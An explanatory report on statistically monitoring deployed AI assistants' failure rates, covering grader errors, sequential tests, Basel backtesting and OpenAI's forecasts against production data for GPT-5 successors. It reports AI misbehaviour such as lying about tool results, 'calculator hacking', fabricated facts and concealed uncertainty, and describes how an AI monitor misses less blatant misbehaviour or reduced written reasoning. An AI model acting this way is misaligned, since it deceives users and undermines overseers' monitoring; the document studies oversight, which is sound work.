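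However, the method does not work for false refund messages. In about 90% of random samples of 1,000 conversations, staff and grader would never disagree, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at the misleading figure of 19. A single false positive in the sample would produce a correction of 100 per 100,000 and make the estimated failure rate negative. Staff would use their time better by reading every flagged conversation and a stratified sample of the others.

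Small human samples can also make monitoring slow. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistical software library, simulates an assistant with 100 machine-graded conversations a week, and people check 20 of them. The true rate of invented statements starts at 28%, just below the alarm threshold of 30%, and begins to climb after week 15. The alarm comes in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. Part of this delay is deliberate, because the method averages over all the weeks since the start and guards against false alarms from repeated checks.

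### Failures that the grader misses

Reading the flagged conversations doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on such misses for a monitor that checks the work of its internal coding agents. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review what it rates 3 or 4, so they will probably miss a serious case that it rates 2.

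OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that OpenAI itself had rated 3. The monitor rated them 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs. On 63 borderline cases it did so in only 69%, although it gave 98.2% at least a 2. Since reviewers would see only the cases rated 3 or higher, a new model that misbehaved just as often but less blatantly could appear to have improved by up to 29%.

The 97.6% is also less certain than it looks, because the ten runs on each transcript are not independent. Even a monitor that caught all 21 transcripts every time could have a true recall as low as 84%. If OpenAI found these transcripts through earlier monitoring, the set would also exclude any kind of failure that monitoring always missed.

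OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour. It removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions, or removed almost all the detail about it, and reran the monitor on examples of that category. Of the cases originally rated 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half still received a 3. The reviewers' count of a new kind of failure could therefore be less than half the true number. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that also pass on unusual cases with lower ratings, which should reduce this gap.

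A failure count can also be zero because it leaves out the problems the grader finds. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 generated conversations, the automatic quality check reported no failures, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. Across 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts, but it had no category for these problems and filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The check that could block a release used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not the grader's categories.

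No formula can correct a zero of this kind, because the Rogan-Gladen correction then gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. The study comes from the company that built the assistant, and its conversations overrepresent difficult orders, so its percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere, but the wiring fault would produce a zero on any traffic. The reviewer could also identify many of the defects only by comparing a reply with earlier messages or the cart. Similarly, the retailer's grader needs the payment records to detect a false refund message such as "Your refund has been sent".

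Human reviewers also miss defects. Two people independently checked 80 of the coffee conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

Finally, a grader can become less sensitive because the model changes how it reasons. Williams and colleagues define a fabricated fact as something the model presents as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise. If the model revealed less in its written reasoning, the grader would detect fewer fabrications, and the observed rate would fall even if the model misled users just as often.

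### Late outcomes and hidden traffic

Some failures become visible only after a delay, so the failure rate should include only conversations old enough for a failure to have been confirmed. Suppose the retailer can confirm a false refund message only when ten days have passed and no money has arrived. If 100,000 conversations and 18 such messages are spread evenly over a 30-day month, staff will have confirmed 12 of the messages by the last day. All 12 come from the 66,667 conversations in the first 20 days, which gives the correct rate of 18 per 100,000. Dividing by all 100,000 conversations would give a rate of 12, misleadingly close to the predicted 10.

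With this correction, the rate is always ten days out of date. For a system whose errors take a year to emerge, such as one that assesses loans, a monthly review would have to rely on earlier signs of trouble. Rao and colleagues also report that true outcomes are often expensive to obtain or never become available.

The count also excludes traffic that nobody is allowed to grade. The ChatGPT measurements by Williams and colleagues left out enterprise accounts, temporary chats, the coding tool Codex, and everything that other companies' software sent directly to the models. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so there is little reason to assume that the excluded conversations resemble the measured ones.

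When a developer can't grade some conversations, it can still calculate how high their failure rate would have to be for the overall rate to reach the limit. Suppose 30% of the retailer's conversations come from business customers whose contracts forbid grading, and the visible 70% have a failure rate of 18 per 100,000. The overall rate reaches the limit of 30 per 100,000 only if the hidden conversations fail at a rate of 58 per 100,000, more than three times the visible rate. Whether that is plausible depends on what the business customers do with the assistant. One of them might agree to run the grader itself and report only the number of failures and the number of conversations, without sharing the text. The developer needs to repeat the calculation whenever the mix of users changes.

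### Interventions that prevent the predicted failure

A prediction can lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of sudden deterioration, and 200 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. Nurses respond to the warnings by treating patients early, which prevents half of these cases, so the hospital observes only 100. The model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, even though it correctly predicted the risk without early treatment.

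The hospital would observe the same 100 cases if the true risk had been 10% and the treatment had done nothing, so the number of deteriorations alone cannot show which explanation is right. A mistake could be dangerous, because if the hospital adjusted the model to predict 10%, fewer patients might get early treatment and the deteriorations would return. A participant in the NIST workshops raised the related question of how a tighter link between monitoring and intervention affects the detection of drift, but Rao and colleagues do not answer it.

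The most direct way to separate the explanations is to withhold the intervention from a random group. This is rarely acceptable for patients, but it may be for trivial failures such as an unhelpful reply. Otherwise the hospital can record who was treated, when, and how ill they were then, and use this to estimate what would have happened without treatment. The estimate is reliable only if the hospital recorded everything that influenced the nurses' decisions.

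Prevented failures can be easier to count with AI assistants. If another program blocks false refund messages, the retailer can include them in the count. Counting is harder when an employee takes over a conversation before the assistant has replied, because there is no message to count. The retailer could run the assistant offline from the point where the employee stepped in and grade its answer. This is deployment simulation applied to a model already in use, and it has the same weakness, since the offline assistant may lack the payment records it would have consulted in the real conversation.

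## Testing whether the observed rate departs from the prediction

The retailer now has to decide whether 18 observed failures contradict a prediction of 10. The calculations below assume that staff have confirmed all 18, so grader errors no longer matter. If the true rate is exactly 10 per 100,000, the probability of 18 or more failures under the Poisson model is about 1.4%. By a common convention, a result with a probability below 5% counts as a departure from the prediction. With 10 expected failures, the threshold is 16, because 16 or more would occur in 4.9% of months.

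This test treats the 10 as exact, which no forecast is.

### Allowing for the prediction's own error

The retailer can instead treat the true rate as unknown and describe it with a *gamma distribution*, a probability curve for quantities that cannot be negative. The curve is set by its mean, here 10, and a number called the *shape*. A larger shape makes the curve narrower. With a shape of 2.3, the true rate has a little under a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast. That factor is close to the median error OpenAI reported for its forecasts.

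Averaging the Poisson probabilities over this curve gives the *negative binomial distribution*, which a spreadsheet can build up one count at a time:

P(0) = (2.3 / 12.3)^2.3 = 2.1%

P(n + 1) = P(n) × (n + 2.3) / (n + 1) × 10 / 12.3

The probability of 17 or fewer failures is 85.8%, so 18 or more would occur in about 14% of months, or one in seven. The first calculation gave one in seventy. A test at the 5% level now needs 25 failures to show a departure from the prediction. The count would have to reach 32, which is above the tolerance limit of 30, to be as improbable as 18 seemed in the first calculation.

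A different calculation suits a prediction that comes straight from a test. The retailer based its forecast on 4 false messages in 2,000 refund questions, and there were 18 in about 5,000 refund conversations in the first month. If the failure rate was the same in both, each of the 22 failures had a 5-in-7 chance of coming from the first month. Under the binomial model, the probability that 18 or more would occur in that month is 20%. This is an *exact test*, meaning it needs no approximation for small counts. It also requires no guess about the typical error of forecasts, but it assumes that the test questions resembled the real ones.

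So the same 18 failures have a probability of 1.4%, 14% or 20%, depending on how much error the retailer allows for in its prediction. If a developer publishes a forecast without a range, whoever checks it has to choose how much error to allow for, and the result of the test can depend on that choice.

The wide margin should not last. After one month, the retailer can combine the forecast with the data by adding the failures to the shape and one month to the exposure, which starts at 0.23 (the original shape divided by the original mean). The new estimate is (2.3 + 18) / (0.23 + 1), or 16.5 per 100,000. The forecast counts for about as much as a quarter of a month of data, so after a few months it hardly affects the estimate. From then on, the useful comparison is between each new month and the measured rate.

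### Departure from the prediction and breach of the limit

A *departure* means the observed rate differs from the prediction by more than chance and the stated error would readily produce. A *breach* means the rate is above the tolerance limit. Either can happen without the other. The examples in the table give rates per 100,000 conversations and assume enough exposure to measure them accurately.

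| | Within the limit of 30 | Above the limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the prediction | Predicted 10, observed 11. The retailer has no reason to act. | Predicted 40, observed 40. The forecast was good, but the assistant is unfit for use. |
| Departs from the prediction | Predicted 10, observed 25. The assistant may keep running while somebody finds the cause. | Predicted 10, observed 45. The retailer has to restrict the assistant before it knows the cause. |

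*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a method that can raise an alarm when a model's error rate exceeds its pre-release level by a chosen tolerance, or when it passes a fixed threshold. In the paper's example, a user might want a warning when accuracy drops 5 points below its level in training, or when it drops below 80%.

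The observed rate can also fall below the prediction. If the retailer predicted 25 and observed 5, no customer would be worse off, but the grader may have stopped detecting the failure. The tests described here detect only increases, so a developer who wants to catch this needs a second threshold below the prediction.

With only a month of data, the test for a breach often has no clear result. Under the Poisson model, a true rate of exactly 30, the limit, produces 40 or more failures in about 5% of months and 20 or fewer in about 4%. A count of 40 is therefore good evidence of a breach, and a count of 20 is good evidence that the rate is within the limit. Counts from 21 to 39 are compatible with either. If the retailer restricted the assistant only at 40 or more, it would miss a true rate of 40 in almost half of all months. If it let the assistant run only at 20 or fewer, it would often restrict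 one that was within the limit. The retailer has to decide whether to require evidence of a breach before restricting the assistant or evidence of compliance before letting it run, and it can't make that decision on statistical grounds alone.

### How much exposure a test needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. With 10 expected failures and a threshold of 16, the test detects a doubled rate in 84% of months. With 9 expected failures and the corresponding threshold of 15, the power is 79%. Testers often aim for 80%, so they need about nine or ten expected failures in any category to detect a doubling.

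For rare failures, this requires a lot of exposure. The table uses the retailer's rate and 1 in 200,000, the rate OpenAI gave as the lower limit of its forecasting method.

| Increase to detect | Expected failures needed | Conversations at 10 in 100,000 | Conversations at 1 in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the predicted rate | about 3 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| Twice the predicted rate | about 10 | 100,000 | 2 million |
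| One and a half times the predicted rate | about 30 | 300,000 | 6 million |

At the retailer's volume, detecting a doubling of a category's rate from 1 in 200,000 would take 20 months of data. A shorter review interval would have to be based on something other than the count.

When the expected count is small, failing to detect a departure is weak evidence that the observed rate matches the prediction. If the predicted rate is one failure a month and the true rate is double that, 14% of months will still have no failures. A developer who reports that a category "matched its prediction" should also report the smallest increase the test could reliably have detected.

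The table assumes an exact prediction, and more exposure cannot compensate for a vague one. Under the gamma distribution above, there is an 8% chance that the true rate was at least 20 from the day of release, so even a perfect measurement of 20 would be only mildly surprising. It might still matter a lot to the retailer because it would show how far the rate is from the limit.

### Testing many categories at once

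Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. If a developer tested 20 independent categories at the 5% level, and every prediction was right, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. (Williams and colleagues avoided this for their main hypotheses by scoring all the forecasts together.)

The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. Each of the 20 categories gets 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For a category with 10 expected failures, the threshold rises from 16 failures to 21, and the power to detect a doubling of the failure rate falls from 84% to 44%.

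Retesting is often better if the developer can wait. The developer tests every category at the ordinary threshold, then tests the flagged ones again on a fresh month of data and acts only if the second count is also 16 or more. The probability of a false alarm in both tests is 0.24%, about the same as under the Bonferroni correction. A real doubling of the rate reaches the threshold in both tests 71% of the time. Retesting delays action by a month, which is reasonable for false refund messages but unacceptable for a category such as help with weapons. A developer can act on the first flag for a few severe categories and retest the rest.

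Clustered failures, such as a dozen from one payment outage, can also cause false alarms. Counting the outage as one incident gives a fairer test if the predicted rate is also for incidents rather than individual failures.

### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks have used a test of this kind, with fixed consequences, since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes how supervisors should check those models.

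Each day the bank's model produces a *value-at-risk* figure, a loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. A day on which the loss is larger is an *exception*. Over 250 trading days, about one year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions in the most recent twelve months and the supervisor places the result in one of three zones:

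- Green, 0 to 4 exceptions: the result itself gives no reason to doubt the model.
- Yellow, 5 to 9 exceptions: the model may be accurate or inaccurate.
- Red, 10 or more exceptions: the model almost certainly has a problem.

The boundaries come from the binomial model. Yellow begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many or fewer. Red begins where this probability reaches 99.99%. The Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps the same boundaries and gives the error probabilities they are based on. The following table is calculated from those probabilities.

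| Share of days the model really covers | Exceptions expected | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions, in the second row, ends the year in the green zone 44% of the time. The cause is again too little exposure, because a year at the permitted rate yields only 2.5 expected exceptions and detecting a doubling requires nine or ten. The Committee recognised that no single threshold would accept accurate models and also reject all the relevant inaccurate ones. A threshold of five would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine each year, and a threshold of ten would pass 78% of models that cover only 97% of days. The Committee therefore chose three zones so that the response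 could grow with the strength of the evidence.

A bank with too many exceptions may have to hold more capital. Under the 1996 rules, the bank multiplied its value-at-risk by 3. In the yellow zone, the supervisor could add between 0.40 for five exceptions and 0.85 for nine, and in the red zone it added 1. The 0.40 is roughly the increase needed to restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days, and if losses follow a normal distribution, value-at-risk has to be about 14% larger to cover 99%, which raises the multiplier of 3 by roughly 0.40. The current rules, set out in the *Internal models approach*, rename the yellow zone amber and start the multiplier at 1.50. It rises to between 1.70 and 1.92 in amber and to 2.00 in red, so the proportional increases are almost unchanged. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

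Under the 1996 framework, supervisors presumed that the yellow-zone penalty applied unless the bank could show that its model was sound. The bank had to record an explanation for every exception; wrongly reported positions or a calculation error would lead to the penalty, while unexpected market volatility might not. Supervisors had almost no discretion in the red zone. The Committee accepted that a sudden change in markets could produce ten exceptions with one common cause, which would violate the test's assumption that days are independent. But it wanted supervisors to accept this explanation only in extraordinary circumstances.

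Two further details of the current rules would suit AI systems. A day when the bank cannot calculate its loss or its value-at-risk counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve the result. If a retailer followed the same rule, a day when the grader was broken would count against the assistant. The rules also test individual trading desks, and a desk loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level. This limit is much looser than the bank-wide boundary of five. The looser limit makes sense when a bank has many desks, because about a tenth of accurate desks would fail every year if the limit were five exceptions.

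For the retailer's 10 expected failures, the Basel boundaries put the yellow zone at 15 to 23 failures and the red zone at 24 or more. The 18 observed failures are in the yellow zone, so the retailer would have to explain them. However, developers and banks have different incentives. A bank that exaggerates its value-at-risk to avoid exceptions has to hold more capital, but a developer can predict a high failure rate without penalty unless somebody also compares the prediction with a tolerance limit.

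### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

These error probabilities apply to a single check, and each further check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the retailer tests each month separately at the 5% level, it has a 23% chance of a false alarm within five months. Testing all the data since release each month instead lowers this to about 14%, because the datasets overlap. If the retailer keeps checking indefinitely, the ordinary test is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

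Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with simulated data whose true mean never changed. They compared an ordinary 90% lower bound on the mean with one designed for continuous monitoring. When they checked once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, both bounds were wrong no more than the allowed 10% of the time. When they checked repeatedly as the data grew to 1,000 observations, the ordinary bound's error rate quickly passed 10%, while the other bound's stayed below it.

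These failures can be severe in practice. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell a change in a system from a change in its grader. It found that a rolling z-test, which it describes as the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. In glide's simulated assistant, computing a fresh interval each week gave four false alarms in 50 weeks without drift. In the version with drift, the more careful method raised its alarm in week 38. The weekly test raised one long before that, but its first alarm came in week 10, before the drift had begun. glide also allowed the careful method a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Such a generous allowance should make alarms come sooner, so week 38 looks even later.

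The retailer could divide the 5% among future checks, as the Bonferroni correction divides it among categories. This reduces statistical power because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive totals.

### Wald's test for a doubling

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a more efficient solution, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It compares two specific rates and stops as soon as the evidence for either is strong enough. For the retailer, the two rates could be the predicted 10 failures per 100,000 and double that, 20 per 100,000.

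After each month, the retailer calculates how much more probable the count was under the doubled rate than under the prediction. The logarithm of this ratio, for a month with *x* failures, is

*x* ln 2 − 10

Each failure adds 0.69 to the running total of evidence that the failure rate has doubled, and each month subtracts 10, the number of extra failures expected in a month if the rate had doubled. The total rises in months with at least 15 failures and falls in all others.

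The stopping limits depend on the permitted errors. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a doubling, Wald's approximations are

upper limit = ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89

lower limit = ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25

The first month's 18 failures give 18 × 0.693 − 10 = 2.48, just short of the upper limit, so the retailer continues the test. If the second month has 17 failures, it adds 1.78, which brings the total to 4.26. This passes the limit, and the retailer accepts the doubled rate. If the second month had 15 failures instead, the total would be only 2.87, and the retailer would need a third month.

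The test is fast when the true rate is one of the two it compares. If the true rate is 10, the test has about a 70% chance of ending in the first month, nearly always with the correct result. If the true rate is 20, the chance of ending in the first month is about 64%. The test tends to take longer when the true rate is 14 or 15, because the total then has little tendency to rise or fall.

Passing the upper limit shows that a rate of 20 fits the data much better than a rate of 10. It does not show that the rate has risen since release, because a steady rate of 17 or 18 would produce the same counts. To detect deterioration, the retailer should replace the forecast with the measured rate and restart the test.

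### CUSUM charts

Wald's test ends when it reaches a decision, but an assistant that behaves well in spring can deteriorate in autumn. If the retailer kept adding to the total, every good month would make later deterioration harder to detect. Suppose the retailer observes 8, 11, 9, 12 and 10 failures in five good months. The total falls to −15.3. If there are 17 and 19 failures in the next two months, the total is still −10.4, and it would take about four more months of 20 failures each to reach the upper limit.

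The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* ln 2 − 10)

After the same five months the total is 0. The 17 raises it to 1.78 and the 19 raises it to 4.95.

A chart that runs indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, so the alarm threshold needs a different interpretation here. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden for procedures that start a new test at every time point, as CUSUM in effect does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. For the retailer's chart, a threshold of *h* therefore guarantees an average run length of at least e^*h* months. Wald's upper limit of 2.89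 would guarantee only 18 months, while a threshold of 4.79 would guarantee ten years. The chart's total of 4.95 exceeds both thresholds.

CUSUM still depends on the assumed distribution. A month with ten ordinary failures and twelve more from one payment outage adds 5.25 to the running total, which is enough to trigger the alarm by itself. The threshold can instead be set from past data. *Who Drifted* did this for Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, using 60 sample streams without drift to find a threshold that kept false alarms at the intended level. With that threshold, however, the detector missed a slight increase in a grader's leniency that a betting method of the kind described next did detect. This approach also requires a drift-free history, which a newly released system doesn't have.

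### Betting against the prediction

Newer sequential methods treat a test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets against the prediction at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the prediction is true, no strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. Rejecting the prediction when the balance reaches 20 euros therefore keeps the false-alarm probability to at most 5%, however often anyone checks the balance. Statisticians call the balance at a given time an *e-value*.

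Wald's ratio is such a bet. A gambler who stakes everything on the rate having doubled has 11.90 euros after the month with 18 failures and about 71 euros after the month with 17. But this gambler bets on only one alternative, so if the true rate were 13, the stake would shrink even though the prediction was wrong. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes how to fix this by spreading the stake over a range of alternatives. It outlines how an operator could use this method to check a deployed classifier's probabilities after each prediction, at the end of each shift or whenever an outside event gives a reason to, without raising the false-alarm rate.

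The retailer can spread its stake according to the gamma distribution used for the forecast. This also produces a *confidence sequence*, a series of ranges with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. At each look, the range contains every rate that would still have left the gambler with less than 20 euros after betting against it.

| Data so far | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
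|---|---|---|
| 18 failures in 100,000 conversations | 10.7 to 28.4 | 8.1 to 33.9 |
| 35 failures in 200,000 conversations | 12.2 to 24.3 | 9.8 to 28.4 |

The extra width is needed so that the retailer can check the results at any time. After two months the sequence excludes the limit of 30, so if the assistant's rate is constant, the retailer can conclude that the assistant is acceptable. The sequence still just includes the predicted 10, which Wald's test has already rejected. Wald's test finished sooner because it compares only two rates, 10 and 20.

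### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

The retailer's sequence assumes a constant rate and the Poisson model. Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor that needs neither assumption. It requires only that the loss on each case be bounded (for example, 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one) and, if the data drift, that the cases be independent. The monitor works in three steps.

1. Before release, calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate from a labelled test set.
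2. After release, update a lower bound on the error rate with each new labelled case, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

The upper bound in the first step allows for error in the prediction. One simulation used 1,000 test cases and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Uncertainty from the test set added about 2.5 points, so the lower bound had to be 7.5 points above the measured pre-release rate before an alarm was possible.

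They also tried the monitor on image classifiers. One network had been trained on clean handwritten digits, and the alarm was set for a 10-point rise in errors. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently trigger it, but shifting and distorting their position did, although a person would arguably find this the mildest change. In a second experiment, which used photographs with three densities of fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. The monitor responded to increased errors rather than to any change in the inputs, which is useful for scheduling reviews. A test that detected only a change in customers' questions would bring forward many reviews of an assistant that was answering them correctly.

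However, these experiments involved errors that occur in several per cent of cases. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest bounds in the paper, has a margin of about 390 per 100,000 after 100,000 conversations, even if the data are checked only once, so it is useless for a rate of 10 per 100,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the data and are much tighter. For very rare failures, counting methods like those above are probably easier to use.

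The monitor can also be slow to detect a recent rise in errors, because for drifting data it tests the average error rate since release. If the retailer's assistant ran at 10 per 100,000 for a year and then jumped to 50, the average would take another year to pass 30. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use betting to test whether the expected error exceeds the limit at any point in time. They tried this on outlier detection and on models that output a set of possible answers. Their false-alarm guarantee covers one test followed over time, so a developer who runs the test on 20 categories must still correct for the number of tests.

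Any such method detects large changes faster than small ones. For one related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is inversely related to the increase in error. A slight deterioration may therefore remain undetected until the next scheduled review, even with continuous monitoring.

The supply of true labels also limits how quickly a monitor can detect a change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds prediction-powered inference to the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas. In its language-model experiment, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. A small model received harder questions from step 200, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The original monitor raised the alarm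 at about step 530 and the extended one at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller and an adaptive weighting of its labels, the alarm came at step 450. Even this best result still needed 170 more human labels after the breach, and the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

The total number of failures can also match the prediction when the types of failure do not. Suppose the retailer predicted eight false messages about card refunds and two about gift vouchers, and observed two and eight. Both totals are ten, so every test of the total would pass. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) addresses this problem for models that estimate the risk of default on loans. Its monitor takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether they fell on the loans that the model rated as risky. A recession that raises all defaults together does not trigger the monitor,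 so a lender would also need a test of the total.

Most of these guarantees also end when somebody replaces the model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that the earlier monitors are valid for one fixed model, but operators of language-model services change their models. It proposes testing a single hypothesis across the whole deployment, that every version keeps its error rate within its own certified allowance. A retailer without such a method has to start a new test, with a new prediction, each time its supplier changes the model. If that happens every two months, a category with one expected failure a month will never accumulate enough data to show that its failure rate has doubled.

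## OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5 models and what production showed

OpenAI has replaced the reasoning model in ChatGPT several times since August 2025, and each replacement needs its own prediction. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation to forecast failure rates for three successors of GPT-5, then compared the forecasts with real traffic. They do not derive review dates from the comparison, but their results show how large an error to expect from such forecasts, which anyone setting a review date would need to know.

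### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a customer asked the retailer's old assistant last month where her refund was. To simulate a deployment, the retailer deletes the old assistant's answer and everything after it, and has the new assistant answer instead. It does the same with many other conversations drawn at random. The share of new answers that contain a false refund message is the predicted failure rate.

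Before release, Williams and colleagues also run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. They add any important ones to the list of failure categories before they freeze the instructions for the grader, which was GPT-5 Thinking in this study.

The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it leaves out how a real customer would react to the new answer and how the conversation might then take a different course from the original. However, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

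The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

Eleven of the 20 failure categories concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment and emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern deception or evasion, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a blind test.

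### Two ways to score a forecast

The *symmetric multiplicative error* is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. If one rate is 10 and the other is 18, the error is 1.8 regardless of which was the forecast. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to every count and one conversation to every total, so no failures in 200,000 conversations becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

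For their statistical tests they used the *binomial negative log-likelihood*, which measures how improbable a forecast made the observed count. With a forecast *p* and *K* failures in *N* conversations, it is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. With the retailer's 18 failures in 100,000 conversations, a forecast of 20 would score better than a forecast of 10. The difference, multiplied by the 100,000 conversations, is 2.48 points. Wald's test produced the same number for that month because it also compares how probable the same count is under two rates.

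The two measures can rank forecasts differently because multiplicative error weights all categories equally, while log-likelihood weights common failures far more heavily. A forecast that is off by a factor of two loses about a hundred times as many log-likelihood points when the failure rate is 500 per 100,000 as when it is 5 per 100,000.

### Direction and level

OpenAI has hard-prompt tests for nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The success rates of 92% and 54% mentioned earlier come from these 13 cases, in which simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and hard prompts 7 times. Hard prompts did slightly better than 54% suggests, since three of their six misses were ties. The extremism test found no failures in any model, so it predicted no change, and Williams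 and colleagues scored that as wrong. In the ten cases where hard prompts predicted a direction, they were right seven times and simulation was right nine times.

Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes of at least 1.5 times. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and hard prompts were right 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

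For the level of each failure rate, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates, across 60 category-model pairs. A correlation this high is easy to reach when some failures are a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

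The individual forecasts are more informative. These are ten of the 20, in failures per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
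| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's worst prediction was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted that the rate would fall far below GPT-5.2's, but it more than tripled. In 700,000 conversations, the predicted rate would produce about 12 cases and the observed rate about 246. Any of the tests in the previous section would have detected the difference within days.

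The large errors were also all underestimates. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. Across the nine content categories, the retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 missed by at least a factor of two five times, again always too low. A developer that allowed for equal errors in both directions would therefore be too optimistic, and could set too long a first review interval if it relied on the forecast.

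### Comparison with the previous model's rates

A developer can also forecast without simulation by assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had expected simulation to beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support that. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average log-likelihood was slightly worse (p = 0.657).

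Three categories that were common or badly forecast largely determined this result. Per 100,000 conversations, simulation did about 100 points worse than the baseline on fabricated facts, 57 points worse on calculator hacking, and 97 points better on lying about tools. Over all 20 categories, it did 65 points worse. A small change in one of these three forecasts could have made simulation better than the baseline on average.

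Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours a baseline that predicts no change. Simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. These figures deserve some caution, because nobody knows before release which categories will change, and selecting the ones that did is bound to make a no-change forecast look bad. Still, simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become more common, by a factor of about three, which could not have been predicted from the old rates.

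### Where the errors came from

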